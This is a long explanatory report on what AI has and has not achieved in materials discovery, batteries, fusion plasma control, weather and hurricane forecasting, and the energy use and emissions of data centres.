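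A good material for carbon capture has to bind carbon dioxide firmly enough to pull it out of a gas, then release it without much heat, and do so thousands of times in damp, dirty conditions. Zeni's group gives carbon capture as one reason for building such models, but it tested only magnetic, electronic and mechanical properties. GNoME's search covers only inorganic crystals, so it leaves out metal-organic frameworks, the sponge-like materials that many chemists are studying for carbon capture. Neither project reported how much carbon dioxide any of its materials absorbs.

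News reports often skip these steps. SciTechDaily's *AI Just Found the Future of Batteries, And It's Not Lithium* describes five porous oxides that researchers at the New Jersey Institute of Technology found with generative AI. The oxides might let batteries use magnesium or zinc instead of lithium. The team had checked them only by computer simulation, the lowest level of evidence, and still hoped to find laboratories to make them.

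### The study that MIT disowned

For about six months there seemed to be direct evidence that AI helps companies turn new materials into products. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, released a paper about an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder, he claimed that teams using an AI tool produced 44 per cent more new materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and came up with 17 per cent more product innovations. The press covered the paper widely, and other researchers discussed it as leading evidence on AI and science.

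MIT disowned the paper on May 16, 2025, after an internal review. In the university's statement, *Assuring an accurate research record*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who were thanked in the paper, said they had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Privacy rules prevented MIT from publishing the review's findings.

The paper's percentages are not evidence for or against AI helping industrial researchers, because the author's own university does not trust the data. Losing the study matters because it reported results for patents and products, while most work in the field only counts crystals.

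### Automated laboratories in 2026

Robots have so far been more convincing at improving known materials than at discovering new ones. Rainbow, a system with four robotic modules, made 3,648 batches of perovskite nanocrystals, tiny crystals that glow in a precise colour. It tuned their efficiency and colour purity at six target colours, then increased production 30-fold, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). Perovskites are also a leading candidate for new solar cells, but Rainbow optimised how well the crystals emit light.

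The overall pace of discovery has not changed much. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) estimates that new materials are predicted orders of magnitude faster than laboratories make them, and concludes that automation has done little to close the gap. One reason is that published synthesis recipes often omit important details, so a model that learns from them lacks those details too.

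Governments are funding AI systems that cover more of the research process. In early 2026 Berkeley Lab announced FORUM-AI, a four-year, $10 million project with four other American institutions to build an AI agent for energy materials. The agent is meant to plan research, run simulations on the Department of Energy's supercomputers and perhaps direct robots. The project's leader, Anubhav Jain, who also worked on A-Lab, wants it to test hundreds of hypotheses in parallel, where a scientist would normally test one at a time.

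### From a computer to a factory

A battery electrolyte is a blend of salts, solvents and additives, and changing one ingredient to improve one property often spoils another. Chibueze Amanchukwu's group at the University of Chicago trained a model called ElectrolyteGPT to write the whole recipe, including the proportions. The group had to collect its own training data because models trained on the usual chemical databases kept proposing drug-like molecules.

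The researchers then mixed the recommended electrolytes and tested them in lithium-metal batteries, which could store more energy than today's lithium-ion cells. Several performed as well as the best existing electrolytes. That is impressive for a young method, but battery makers have little reason to switch to a new electrolyte that is no better.

If a later recipe does beat the one in use, engineers must still show that it lasts, often by charging and discharging a cell 1,000 times or more. At four hours per full cycle, 1,000 cycles take about five and a half months, and every change to the recipe can mean starting again.

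AI may shorten this step a lot. Researchers at the University of Michigan built a system that predicts a cell's lifetime after about 50 cycles, which would take eight days at the same pace. It cuts testing time and energy by up to 95 per cent, according to Jacobs in *New AI model can predict battery lifespan after only 50 cycles*. The system was trained on small cylindrical cells but also made accurate predictions for the larger pouch cells of Farasis, a battery maker that funded the work. It would be less reliable for cells with an unfamiliar chemistry, which might wear out in ways that earlier cells did not.

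A new material must also be practical to manufacture. *Born-Qualified* (2026), which draws on a workshop of specialists in automated materials research, describes a "valley of death" between the laboratory and the factory. Problems of scale do not show up in a single small sample, and they are often harder to define than the properties researchers optimise at the start. A powder that works in gram quantities may clump when made by the tonne, or need a solvent that a factory cannot safely use. The specialists proposed building such constraints into the search from the beginning.

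The lithium-ion battery took 11 years to get from its key material to the market. John Goodenough's group reported that material, lithium cobalt oxide for the positive electrode, in 1980. Akira Yoshino combined it with a carbon-based negative electrode in a working prototype in 1985, and Sony began selling the battery in 1991. A better search for materials might have shortened the first five years. Turning the prototype into a product took the other six, and a company starting with an AI-designed material would face much the same work. At that pace, a prototype that worked today would go on sale at the end of 2032.

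A new battery material also has to beat what Chinese factories can make cheaply and in enormous volume, and those factories will have improved further by then. Steven Prast, chief operating officer of the battery start-up Holyvolt, told Fortune that "we will not be able to out-China China" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'I've seen this movie before'*).

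## Can AI bring fusion power and a cleaner grid sooner?

AI already helps run experimental fusion machines, but no fusion machine has produced more electricity than it uses, and the hardest remaining work is mostly physical. AI also saves money on today's power grids, but wind and solar projects spend years waiting for permits, grid connections and equipment, and software can shorten only some of those waits.

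### Holding a plasma in place

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel has to be heated to about 100 million °C. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and it would cool at once if it touched a wall. Magnetic-confinement machines use magnetic fields to keep it away from the walls. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vessel that combines the field from its coils with the field of a strong current running through the plasma. A stellarator needs no such current, which makes it steadier, but its twisted coils make it much harder to design.

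A tall, narrow plasma holds its heat better than a round one but tends to shoot up or down. In a simulated British tokamak, such a displacement doubles about every 1.5 milliseconds (*Praxist*, 2026). At that rate, a plasma 1 mm out of place would be about 10 cm out after 10 milliseconds. No person could react in time, so automatic controllers adjust the magnetic coils. Engineers traditionally build a separate controller for each quantity, such as height or current, and have to redo much of the work for every new plasma shape.

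In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center replaced this set of controllers with one neural network, a specialised scientific model. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes how they trained it in a simulator. The network received sensor readings and targets, and set the voltages on 19 coils. A formula scored each moment by how close the plasma was to its target shape, position and current, and training gradually adjusted the network to earn higher scores. A much larger second network estimated the long-term value of each action, but only during training, so the network that ran the real machine could be small enough to act 10,000 times a second.

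Because no simulator matches a real tokamak exactly, Degrave's group added sensor noise and delays, varied the plasma's properties, and ended any simulated run that strayed into conditions the simulator models badly. The network then worked on the Swiss tokamak TCV without further tuning. In a test of about a second, its typical error in the plasma's outline was 0.75 cm, against a goal of 2 cm. It also kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. The group thought older methods could probably have done the same with far more engineering, so the main gain was in design time.

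A different problem is the tearing instability, in which the magnetic surfaces that hold the plasma break. It often ends in a disruption, a sudden collapse of the plasma. A few disruptions could permanently damage ITER, the giant international tokamak under construction in France. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a controller to keep the plasma's pressure high and the risk of tearing low. A separate model, trained on past experiments, estimated both 25 milliseconds ahead. The score was:

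- the predicted pressure, if the predicted risk is below a threshold k
- k minus the predicted risk, otherwise

The Princeton-led team tried three thresholds on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. At 0.5 and 0.7, the plasma lasted until the planned end, whereas an earlier run under conventional control had collapsed. At 0.2, the most cautious setting, the controller failed. The model predicted the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, but the heating power was already at the minimum set by the operators, a limit that had not been included in the training. Three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the team called the work a proof of concept.

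### Since 2025

Most learned controllers were one-off demonstrations, according to *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025). The paper describes a common system that checks the sensor data, runs several models and passes their commands to the machine. The system had already supported five different experiments, and a power plant would need something similar.

Researchers have tried learned control on more machines. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) reports a test of shape control on Britain's MAST Upgrade. On China's EXL-50U, researchers used a learned controller for the plasma's height. In simulation, it was about as accurate as the standard controller and worked the coils less hard, according to *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026). The improvement is useful but modest,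 and the comparison would be more convincing on the real machine. At DIII-D, another controller controlled how fast different layers of the plasma rotate (*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, 2026).

Federico Felici, who helped lead the 2022 work, now runs Fusionality, a start-up that sells control systems. He says about 80 per cent of every fusion company's control system is the same, and he would not advocate letting AI run a whole reactor, according to 24tv.ua's *Колишні інженери Google збираються приборкати найгарячішу плазму у Всесвіті*. He sees AI as a way to improve individual parts.

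The most prominent partnership is between Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), which is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts. They announced it in October 2025, after four years of joint work. The first task is to plan how to run SPARC, which CFS's *Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level* compares to planning a flight. DeepMind's fast plasma simulator, TORAX, lets an AI system try many combinations of fuelling, heating and magnet currents before anyone runs them on the machine. The second task would be to help control SPARC in real time, for instance by moving the plasma so that its exhaust heat does not damage the walls. DeepMind is working to improve SPARC's modelling and operation, not its core design, as Commercial Fusion's *deepmind and cfs announce research partnership* points out.

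CFS is also building a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of SPARC, with the chipmaker Nvidia. CFS's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said in January that the twin would compress "years of manual experimentation into weeks of virtual optimization" (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). The twin is meant to learn from each SPARC pulse (Antipov, 2026), so nobody can check the claim until SPARC runs.

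### Did Gemini help to design a reactor?

In October 2026 Udinmwen (2026), in *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors*, credited Gemini with helping to solve a 59-year-old fusion mystery in hours. The mystery is a conjecture by the physicist Harold Grad about this equation:

(∇ × B) × B = ∇p

The left side is the force from the magnetic field B, and the right side is the change in the plasma's pressure p from place to place. A plasma stays in place when the two balance everywhere. In 1967 Grad conjectured that smooth solutions do not exist for ring-shaped plasmas without a special symmetry, such as that of a perfect doughnut. Stellarators lack that symmetry, so the conjecture cast doubt on whether a perfect stellarator field was possible even in theory.

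Three mathematicians disproved it in September 2026 by showing that such solutions exist. Days later, *Analytic toroidal 3D MHD equilibria and steady Euler flows with invariant surfaces* (Landreman, 2026) gave the first explicit formulas for solutions with the kind of twisting field that confinement needs. Landreman, a physicist at the University of Maryland, found the formulas with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro and checked every equation by hand. One family of solutions comes from stretching a known doughnut-shaped field in one horizontal direction and squeezing it in the other.

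Landreman's fields still looked the same after a half-turn about a horizontal axis, and his paper listed removing this symmetry as an open problem. Issan, Citrin and colleagues gave the paper and its open questions to a small group of Gemini 4 agents, which produced promising candidate solutions within hours (*Analytic non-axisymmetric 3D MHD equilibria without stellarator symmetry*, 2026). The researchers chose the problem, steered the agents and rederived every result themselves.

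The new formulas are useful for testing stellarator design software. These programs need only half as many numbers to describe a field with the half-turn symmetry, so an exact solution without that symmetry tests parts of the code that Landreman's cannot. The formulas are not a reactor design, and neither Issan's nor Landreman's group says how to build coils that would produce such fields.

Proxima Fusion, a stellarator company in Munich, uses Gemini for work that is closer to engineering. Its researchers use the chat program Slack to ask an agent for a simulation, and the agent writes the set-up files, runs the job and returns charts. A second agent checks each command and asks a person to approve anything unusual. According to Google Cloud's *Proxima Fusion*, 30 researchers are testing the system. It lets each of them run more simulations at once, although a single simulation can still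 take hours or days. Google Cloud, which sells the service, says the system is speeding up the design work dramatically but gives no figures.

### What better control leaves undone

The standard measure of a fusion machine is Q, the fusion energy released divided by the energy used to heat the plasma. Only the National Ignition Facility in California, which uses lasers, has passed Q = 1. SPARC's designers are aiming for a Q above 10.

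A power station needs a Q well above 1. Suppose a plant's heating systems deliver half of the electricity they draw to the plasma, and the plant turns 40 per cent of its heat into electricity. For every megawatt of heating that reaches the plasma, the plant draws 2 megawatts of electricity and generates 0.4 × (Q + 1) megawatts. It therefore breaks even at Q = 4, before counting the power for magnets, pumps and refrigeration.

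Several other problems have little to do with control:

- **Fuel.** A plant with 1 gigawatt of fusion heat, enough for about 400 megawatts of electricity, would burn roughly 56 kg of tritium a year. The world's civilian stock is only a few tens of kilograms, and half of any stock decays in about 12 years. Plants will have to breed their own from lithium, which no fusion machine has yet done at the scale required.
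- **Materials.** Neutrons carry about 80 per cent of the energy from deuterium–tritium fusion, and they gradually damage the walls they hit.
- **Cost.** CFS had raised nearly $3 billion by January 2026, and Proctor (2026), in *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*, reported the next round in July. SPARC will not sell any electricity.
- **Construction.** Each of SPARC's main magnets weighs about 24 tons, according to POWER Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Siemens, NVIDIA Will Develop Fusion Digital Twin*.

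CFS says its magnets made SPARC possible. In Shankland (2026), *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, the company's chief science officer, Brandon Sorbom, recalls that expert reviewers accepted the plasma physics and doubted only that anyone could build the magnets. CFS successfully tested a large prototype magnet in 2021. The magnets use a superconductor that makes stronger fields, so the machine can be smaller and cheaper. Plasma control may matter more in a commercial plant, where frequent disruptions would be unacceptable.

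| Machine | Milestone | Official date |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC (CFS) | Starts operating | 2027 |
| Helion's first plant | Supplies Microsoft with electricity | 2028 |
| ARC (CFS) | Supplies Google with 200 megawatts | Early 2030s |
| Proxima Fusion's first plant | Supplies the grid | 2030s |
| ITER | Starts research operation | 2034 |
| ITER | Uses deuterium and tritium | 2039 |

The SPARC date comes from a May news report reposted in BrothersJudd Blog's *THE FUTURE ALWAYS HAPPENS FASTER THAN YOU EXPECT* (2026). In late August, CFS said only that operations would start "in coming months". Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025) gave the date as late 2026 or early 2027 when the DeepMind partnership began, so there is no sign yet that AI has brought it forward.

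ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, says a fusion plant will "never" be connected to the grid in the next five to ten years, according to Antena 3's *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă*, citing the *Financial Times*. Even if he is wrong and ARC opens on time, it will have only a small effect at first. A 400-megawatt plant running 90 per cent of the time generates about 3 terawatt-hours a year, around a ten-thousandth of the world's electricity.

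### Savings on today's grid

Cleaner power in the next decade therefore depends mainly on plants that people can already build, and AI helps to run them. Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment, so operators keep spare plants ready, often gas-fired ones, in case the wind drops. Better forecasts let operators keep fewer plants in reserve.

In 2019 Google and DeepMind reported that using a neural network to predict the output of 700 megawatts of American wind farms 36 hours ahead had raised the value of their power by roughly 20 per cent. The comparison was with selling the power without any advance commitment, so the figure probably overstates the gain over ordinary forecasting. It also does not measure any cut in fuel use or emissions.

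Gains in plant operation are smaller. McKinsey reported in 2022 that a neural network it built with the American power company Vistra made one large plant about 2 per cent more efficient by advising operators on settings, saving about $4.5 million a year. McKinsey has an interest in the result, but a gain of this size is plausible, and it is clearly incremental.

AI could also help existing power lines carry more electricity. Lines can safely carry more current in cold or windy weather, so sensors and forecasts can show when they have spare capacity. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that such methods could free up to 175 gigawatts of transmission capacity worldwide, but nobody has yet measured this gain on real grids.

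### The queue

People who argue that knowledge is not the main limit on clean power point mainly to connection queues. Before a plant can join an American grid, the operator studies whether it would overload any equipment and who should pay for upgrades. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted nearly 2,300 gigawatts of generation and storage waiting at the end of 2024, more than the capacity of all the power plants then running in the country. If past applications are a guide, most of it will never be built. Only 13 per cent of the capacity in applications made between 2000 and 2019 was operating by the end of 2024. Projects completed in 2023 had typically taken about five years from application to operation, up from less than two in 2008.

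The studies are well suited to software, because when one project withdraws, the operator may have to recalculate the effects of the others. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the American Midwest, tested a program called SUGAR that reproduced in about ten days a study that had originally taken nearly two years. SUGAR relies mostly on conventional optimisation, so the result is evidence for automation in general rather than AI in particular. In April 2025 PJM, the largest American grid operator, announced that it would work with Google on AI tools for handling applications.

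If studies take three of the five years and software makes them ten times faster, the total falls to 2.3 years. This assumes developers are ready to build as soon as the studies end, but many are not. In 2025 PJM said about 46 gigawatts of projects had finished its process but were still not built, which it blamed on permits, finance and supply chains.

AI may help with permits too. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is developing tools that search past environmental reviews and sort public comments, which could save officials months of reading. These tools would do little to resolve lawsuits or a county's opposition to a wind farm.

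Changing the rules can speed up a grid connection queue more than better analysis can. Britain's queue had passed 700 gigawatts under a system that mostly served projects in order of application. The national system operator began favouring projects that were ready to build and needed by the country, and in December 2025 it gave priority to about 283 gigawatts of generation and storage. Those projects still need equipment and lines. The International Energy Agency found in 2025 that buyers were waiting up to four years for large transformers, and that a new transmission line in a rich country typically takes four to eight years to build.

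## What has AI changed in weather and climate prediction?

AI has made weather forecasts more accurate and greatly reduced the computing power needed to run them, and the main European and American weather services now use AI models every day alongside their older ones. In 2025 and 2026 an AI model was often better than official forecasters at predicting where hurricanes would go. There is much less evidence that better forecasts have saved lives or crops. AI has also done less for climate projections, which look decades ahead.

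### Two ways to make a forecast

The older method, numerical weather prediction, divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes. A computer combines measurements from satellites, weather stations, ships and aircraft into a best estimate of the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity in every box. It then uses physical equations for how air moves and heats up to calculate the state of each box a few minutes later, and repeats this until it reaches the date of the forecast. Halving the width of the boxes takes about eight times as much computing, because there are four times as many boxes and the time steps must be half as long.

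A learned model forecasts the weather without solving the equations of physics. Developers train a neural network to predict the world's weather from its state at the two preceding moments, adjusting the network to reduce its error. The usual training data is ERA5, a European record that uses a physics-based model to fill the gaps between old measurements. Most learned models also start each forecast from a physics-based estimate of the current weather, so they build on the older method more than they replace it.

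GraphCast, which Google DeepMind released in 2023, was more accurate than the best physics-based single forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. But it was trained to minimise the average squared error, which blurs forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. If a storm is equally likely to pass 200 km north or 200 km south of a city, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error shows a faint storm spread over both paths, although the real storm will take only one.

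### How a diffusion model makes an ensemble

Small errors in the starting conditions grow quickly, so weather services run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each begin slightly differently. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, built an ensemble with a diffusion model, the same kind of generative AI that MatterGen uses to design crystals. It works as follows:

1. The program fills a map of the world with random numbers.
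2. A neural network refines the map in several rounds, using the weather now and 12 hours ago as a guide, until the noise has become a plausible change in the weather.
3. The program adds this change to the current weather, which gives a forecast for 12 hours ahead.
4. It treats that forecast as the new current weather and starts again with fresh noise. Thirty repeats give a 15-day forecast.

Running the whole process again with different random numbers gives another possible future. Each one is as sharp as real weather, and if 10 out of 50 show a storm over a city, the forecast chance of a storm there is 20 per cent.

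The standard score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is better:

score = average |X − y| − ½ × average |X − X′|

Here y is what happened, and X and X′ are forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble. If the temperature turns out to be 25°C, an ensemble of two 23°C forecasts scores 2. An ensemble of 21°C and 25°C has the same average error but scores 1, because its spread reflected the real uncertainty.

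GenCast, an AI weather model, beat the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), then the world's best, on 97.4 per cent of 1,320 accuracy measures for 2019. It produced one 15-day forecast in about eight minutes on a single Google AI chip.

Price and colleagues also estimated how much the forecasts are worth to someone deciding whether to prepare for bad weather. Preparing is worthwhile when the probability of the event is higher than the cost of preparing divided by the loss it would prevent. If relief supplies for a heatwave cost a twentieth of the harm they avert, the threshold is 5 per cent. They calculated that in an example like this, GenCast's forecasts were worth 1.9 times as much as ECMWF's, but they did not measure what people actually did with the forecasts.

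Newer systems are faster because they put the random numbers inside the network and produce each forecast step in one pass, as *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) describes. They are still generative, but are specialised scientific models, not general-purpose ones.

### What the weather services run

ECMWF, which serves 35 countries, put a single AI forecast into daily use in February 2025 and an AI ensemble of 51 forecasts in July. ECMWF (2025) says the ensemble is up to 20 per cent better than physics-based models on some measures, runs more than ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy. Part of the energy saving comes from a coarser grid, with boxes 31 km wide instead of 9 km. By the rule above, a physics-based model on the coarser grid would use about a fortieth of the computing, so the AI method accounts for very roughly a 25-fold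 saving.

ECMWF's annual review, *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, reports that the AI system's errors were 5 to 15 per cent lower than those of the physics-based system for most variables. The physics-based system also improved in 2025, with its biggest gain in over a decade. ECMWF still needs it for fine detail and for the links between air, sea and ice. The AI system is catching up on some of these, and added forecasts of waves and snow cover in May 2026, according to ECMWF (2026).

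The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched AI models in December 2025. The model that makes a single forecast uses up to 99.7 per cent less computing than the older one (ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models*, 2026). The AI ensemble needs 9 per cent of the usual computing (WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*), and in early tests it stayed accurate 18 to 24 hours further ahead than the physics-based one. NOAA also runs an ensemble that combines the two and has consistently beaten both (insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, 2025). This is probably because the two methods make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

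Google's latest model uses live satellite images to make a new forecast every hour instead of every six hours. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) compared it with ECMWF's AI ensemble from July 1 to August 11, 2026, and found that its upper-atmosphere forecasts were about 10 per cent better in the first week. The comparison is Google's own and covers only six weeks.

According to the same paper, forecasts used to improve by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast became as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. WeatherNext 3 improved by about six hours on a model Google had published some 15 months earlier. At the old pace, that gain would have taken two and a half years, so progress has been roughly twice as fast.

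AI models are weaker on some extremes. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) found that none of three leading AI models beat the physics-based forecast for the lowest temperature during a heatwave. Hot nights are dangerous because they keep people's bodies from recovering from the heat.

### Hurricanes

The US National Hurricane Center checks its forecasts every year against where each storm went. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025, the first season in which the center used AI models. The table shows the average error in forecast storm position, converted to kilometres. Every row covers the same set of forecasts.

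| Forecast | Atlantic, 3 days ahead | Atlantic, 5 days ahead | Eastern Pacific, 3 days ahead | Eastern Pacific, 5 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 123 | 321 | 84 | 162 |
| Official forecast | 151 | 312 | 97 | 207 |
| European physics-based model | 190 | 323 | 131 | 252 |
| American physics-based model | 238 | 671 | 145 | 295 |

DeepMind's model was best in three of the four columns and close to the official forecast in the other. The comparison may understate its value, because official forecasters could see its output and probably borrowed from it. Cangialosi and Martinez also co-wrote DeepMind's paper on the model, so this is not a fully independent check. But anyone can recalculate the errors, which are distances between published forecasts and recorded positions.

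Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that its model gives forecasters an extra day of accuracy over the best older models, equal to about a decade of progress. The gain is smaller against the official forecast, which blends many models with human judgement. Official errors one to three days ahead have fallen by about 75 per cent over the past couple of decades, halving about every ten years. At that pace, DeepMind's 18 per cent advantage over the official forecast at three days in the Atlantic equals about three years of progress.

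The AI model's lead in predicting a storm's path grew in 2026. By September 6, its five-day track errors were as much as 30 per cent smaller than the official forecast's, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). Three days before Hurricane Isaias hit Florida in October, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The main physics-based ensembles put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*).

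The model does less well at predicting how strong a storm will be. In 2025, its error in wind speed three days ahead was 27 km/h in the Atlantic, the same as the official forecast's, and 24 km/h in the eastern Pacific, where the official forecast's was 19 km/h. ECMWF's AI ensemble has tended to predict storms that are far too weak. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that DeepMind's models still underestimate cyclone winds, even after further training on recent operational data.

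AI forecasts can also be inconsistent from one update to the next. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track forecast was the most accurate overall but swung back and forth, while the official one shifted gradually. Officials who order evacuations need a forecast that doesn't reverse six hours later. Forecasters are also uneasy that they cannot tell why the model is right or wrong, according to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

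### Have the forecasts saved lives or crops?

Tropical cyclones have killed more than 700,000 people over the past 50 years, or about 14,000 a year, according to Google DeepMind. Better forecasts could prevent some of these deaths, but only where people hear the warning and have somewhere safe to go. DeepMind says its model helped the hurricane center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly before it hit Jamaica in October 2025, which gave people more time to prepare. The forecast plausibly saved lives, but nobody can measure how many because we can't observe how many people would have died with a worse one.

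The largest attempt to put AI forecasts to use was in India, where in 2025 the agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers predictions, up to four weeks ahead, of when the monsoon rains would arrive. The timing matters because seed sown before a dry spell can die. The forecasts blended two AI models, which researchers had chosen by testing how well they predicted the start of the rains, not just general weather (*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, 2026). According to the Innovation Commission, a body that promotes such projects, the forecasts also correctly predicted an unusual pause in the monsoon's advance, which farmers had not heard about from any other forecast.

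Agri Times reports that 31 to 52 per cent of farmers used the forecast to change planting decisions, such as when to sow or which crop to grow, but this does not show that they harvested more. The University of Chicago, which helped to run the programme, says early forecasts nearly doubled farmers' annual incomes in one study, but that study did not measure the effect of the 2025 messages.

Randomised trials of other forecasts have had mixed results. The Innovation Commission (2025) reports one in which farmers who learned that the season would be longer than they had expected spent 34 per cent more on preparing their crops. In another, in Maharashtra, India, farmers who received weather and market information by text message did not change their behaviour. The case for sending forecasts is still strong, because the messages cost less than half a cent per farmer, or under $190,000 for all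 38 million, not counting the research behind the forecasts.

Researchers are running a randomised trial in 319 rural communities in the Indian state of Bihar that may show whether flood warnings save lives. The programme combines Google's flood forecasts with phone alerts and local volunteers. Communities in the programme were 27 per cent more likely to receive any alert during the 2022 flood season, according to PreventionWeb. The trial will also measure incomes, illness and deaths (J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*).

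These are all ways of adapting to weather, including weather that climate change has made worse. They do not slow warming, which depends on emissions.

### Weather is not climate

Weather is the state of the atmosphere at a particular time, and climate is the pattern of weather over decades. A weather forecast depends mostly on knowing current conditions, and loses most of its accuracy after about two weeks. A climate projection estimates how averages and extremes will change as greenhouse gases build up, not whether it will rain on a given day in 2060.

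Learned models are badly suited to projecting future climate because it will include conditions missing from their training data. The laws of physics will still hold in a warmer world, but a network trained on the past may not produce sensible results in those conditions. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in 2025 by retraining an AI weather model without any hurricanes of Category 3 or above in its data. The model could not predict Category 5 storms. It did better when they removed the strong storms from only one ocean, because it had seen similar storms elsewhere. A record heatwave in Paris might likewise resemble past weather in Seville, but a model has no data from hotter places to help it predict records in the hottest parts of the world.

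Weather services can limit the problem by retraining their models on recent data. Google trained the current version of WeatherNext 3 on data up to June 30, 2026, which include nearly all the warming so far. This isn't possible for a projection of 2060, because no observations from that year exist yet.

Hybrid models combine physical equations with machine learning. NeuralGCM, a Google model that supplied part of India's monsoon forecast, solves the equations for large-scale air movement and uses a neural network only for processes too small for its grid to capture, such as clouds. The network handles one column of air at a time, so it can apply what it learned in a warm place to a cool place that has warmed up.

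Dmitrii Kochkov and colleagues tested their model, NeuralGCM, by giving it the observed sea temperatures of past decades and letting it simulate the atmosphere. It followed the rise in global temperature well over about 40 years. When they raised the sea temperatures by 1 or 2°C, the model behaved roughly as expected, but with an extra 4°C it did not, and they concluded that it could not extrapolate to a very different climate. It also takes sea temperatures as given, whereas a full climate model has to predict them. So hybrid models like NeuralGCM can be used to study the recent climate and small changes from it with less computing power, but they cannot yet replace physics-based projections.

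### Why weather moved faster than medicine

Weather prediction has all three features that Hassabis looks for in a scientific problem: a huge range of possible answers, plenty of data and a clear quantity to improve. DeepMind trained its cyclone model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. By comparison, the best-known count of AI drugs included only ten Phase II trial results.

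Feedback is also much faster. A five-day forecast can be checked after five days, and Rasp and colleagues needed only six weeks to compare three AI systems in live use. Researchers can test a new model immediately on a past year that they left out of its training. The main trial of rentosertib, by contrast, will take about three years to collect its main data. A weather service can also try out a new forecast safely by running it beside the old one for months before anyone relies on it. GraphCast appeared in 2023, and by the end of 2025 NOAA had an AI ensemble in daily use that grew out of its work on adapting GraphCast.

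Climate projection is a useful test of this explanation. It involves the same atmosphere as weather forecasting, much of the same data and some of the same researchers, but projections take decades to check, and AI has made far less difference. Seasonal farming advice is in between, since each monsoon gives researchers just one new result a year.

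## Does AI cut more emissions than it causes?

Nobody knows whether AI cuts more emissions than it causes, because nobody has measured how much it saves. Data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI and most other online services, cause about half a per cent of the carbon dioxide from burning fuel. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, estimates that AI could save about four times what data centres emit in 2035, but only if companies adopt it far more widely than they do now. Most of the claimed savings come from small specialised programs, not from the large general-purpose models that cause most of the growth in electricity use.

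### What data centres use

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before and slightly more than 1.5 per cent of the world's total. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), published in April, projects that they will use 945 TWh in 2030 and 1,193 TWh in 2035. The agency's November outlook raises the 2030 figure to about 1,000 TWh and attributes about 75 per cent of the increase to data centres built for AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

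The IEA builds these estimates from the number of servers that manufacturers ship. It works out how much power a typical server draws:

average power = idle power + (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation

It then multiplies the result by an overhead for cooling and other equipment, which averaged 1.38 in 2025. A server that draws 2 kilowatts when idle and 10 at most would average 6 kilowatts at half its capacity, or about 8.3 with the overhead.

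This method works well a few years ahead, because servers have to be built before they can use electricity, and a shortage of memory chips currently limits how many servers companies can build. It works less well further out. The IEA's four cases for 2035 range from 942 to 1,637 TWh, depending mainly on how fast people adopt AI and how efficient it becomes.

AI-focused data centres used roughly 150 TWh in 2025, a little under a third of the total for all data centres. The April projection puts their use at 465 TWh in 2030, about half of the total. These figures only approximate AI's share, since some AI runs in ordinary data centres.

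Generating electricity for data centres released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, according to the IEA's *AI and climate change*. The agency's latest projection is around 300 million tonnes in 2030, as reported in Kitson (2026), *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. For 2035, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives about 350 million tonnes, or 2 per cent of emissions from all power generation.

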